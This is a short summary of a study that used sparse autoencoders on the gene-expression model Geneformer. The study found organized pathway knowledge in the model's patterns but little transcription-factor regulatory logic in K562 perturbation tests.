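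*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) describes a case that experiments did not confirm. A sparse autoencoder represents a network's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns chosen from thousands. About half of the patterns in the model Geneformer matched known pathways or other gene groups. When Kendiukhov switched off 50 of them one at a time, predictions for genes in the matching group typically changed 2.4 times as much as those for other genes. The matching groups therefore described reasonably well what the patterns do in the model.

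If the patterns also captured regulation, silencing a transcription factor should change the patterns that contain its targets. Kendiukhov tested this with data from K562 cells. Silencing changed at least one pattern for 92 of 100 genes, but the changed patterns matched the known targets for only 3 of 48 transcription factors. With a second autoencoder, trained on several tissues, they matched for five transcription factors, none of them among the original three, so some of these matches may be due to chance.

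Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes are active together but very little about which gene controls which. The test may have missed some real links, because it used only 20 cells for each silenced gene and TRRUST lists only a fraction of true targets. *AI and computational methods for reconstructing cell-state-specific gene regulatory networks*, a 2026 review, also advises caution about failed predictions, which may result from the design of the perturbation or the state of the cells as well as from an error in the inferred network.
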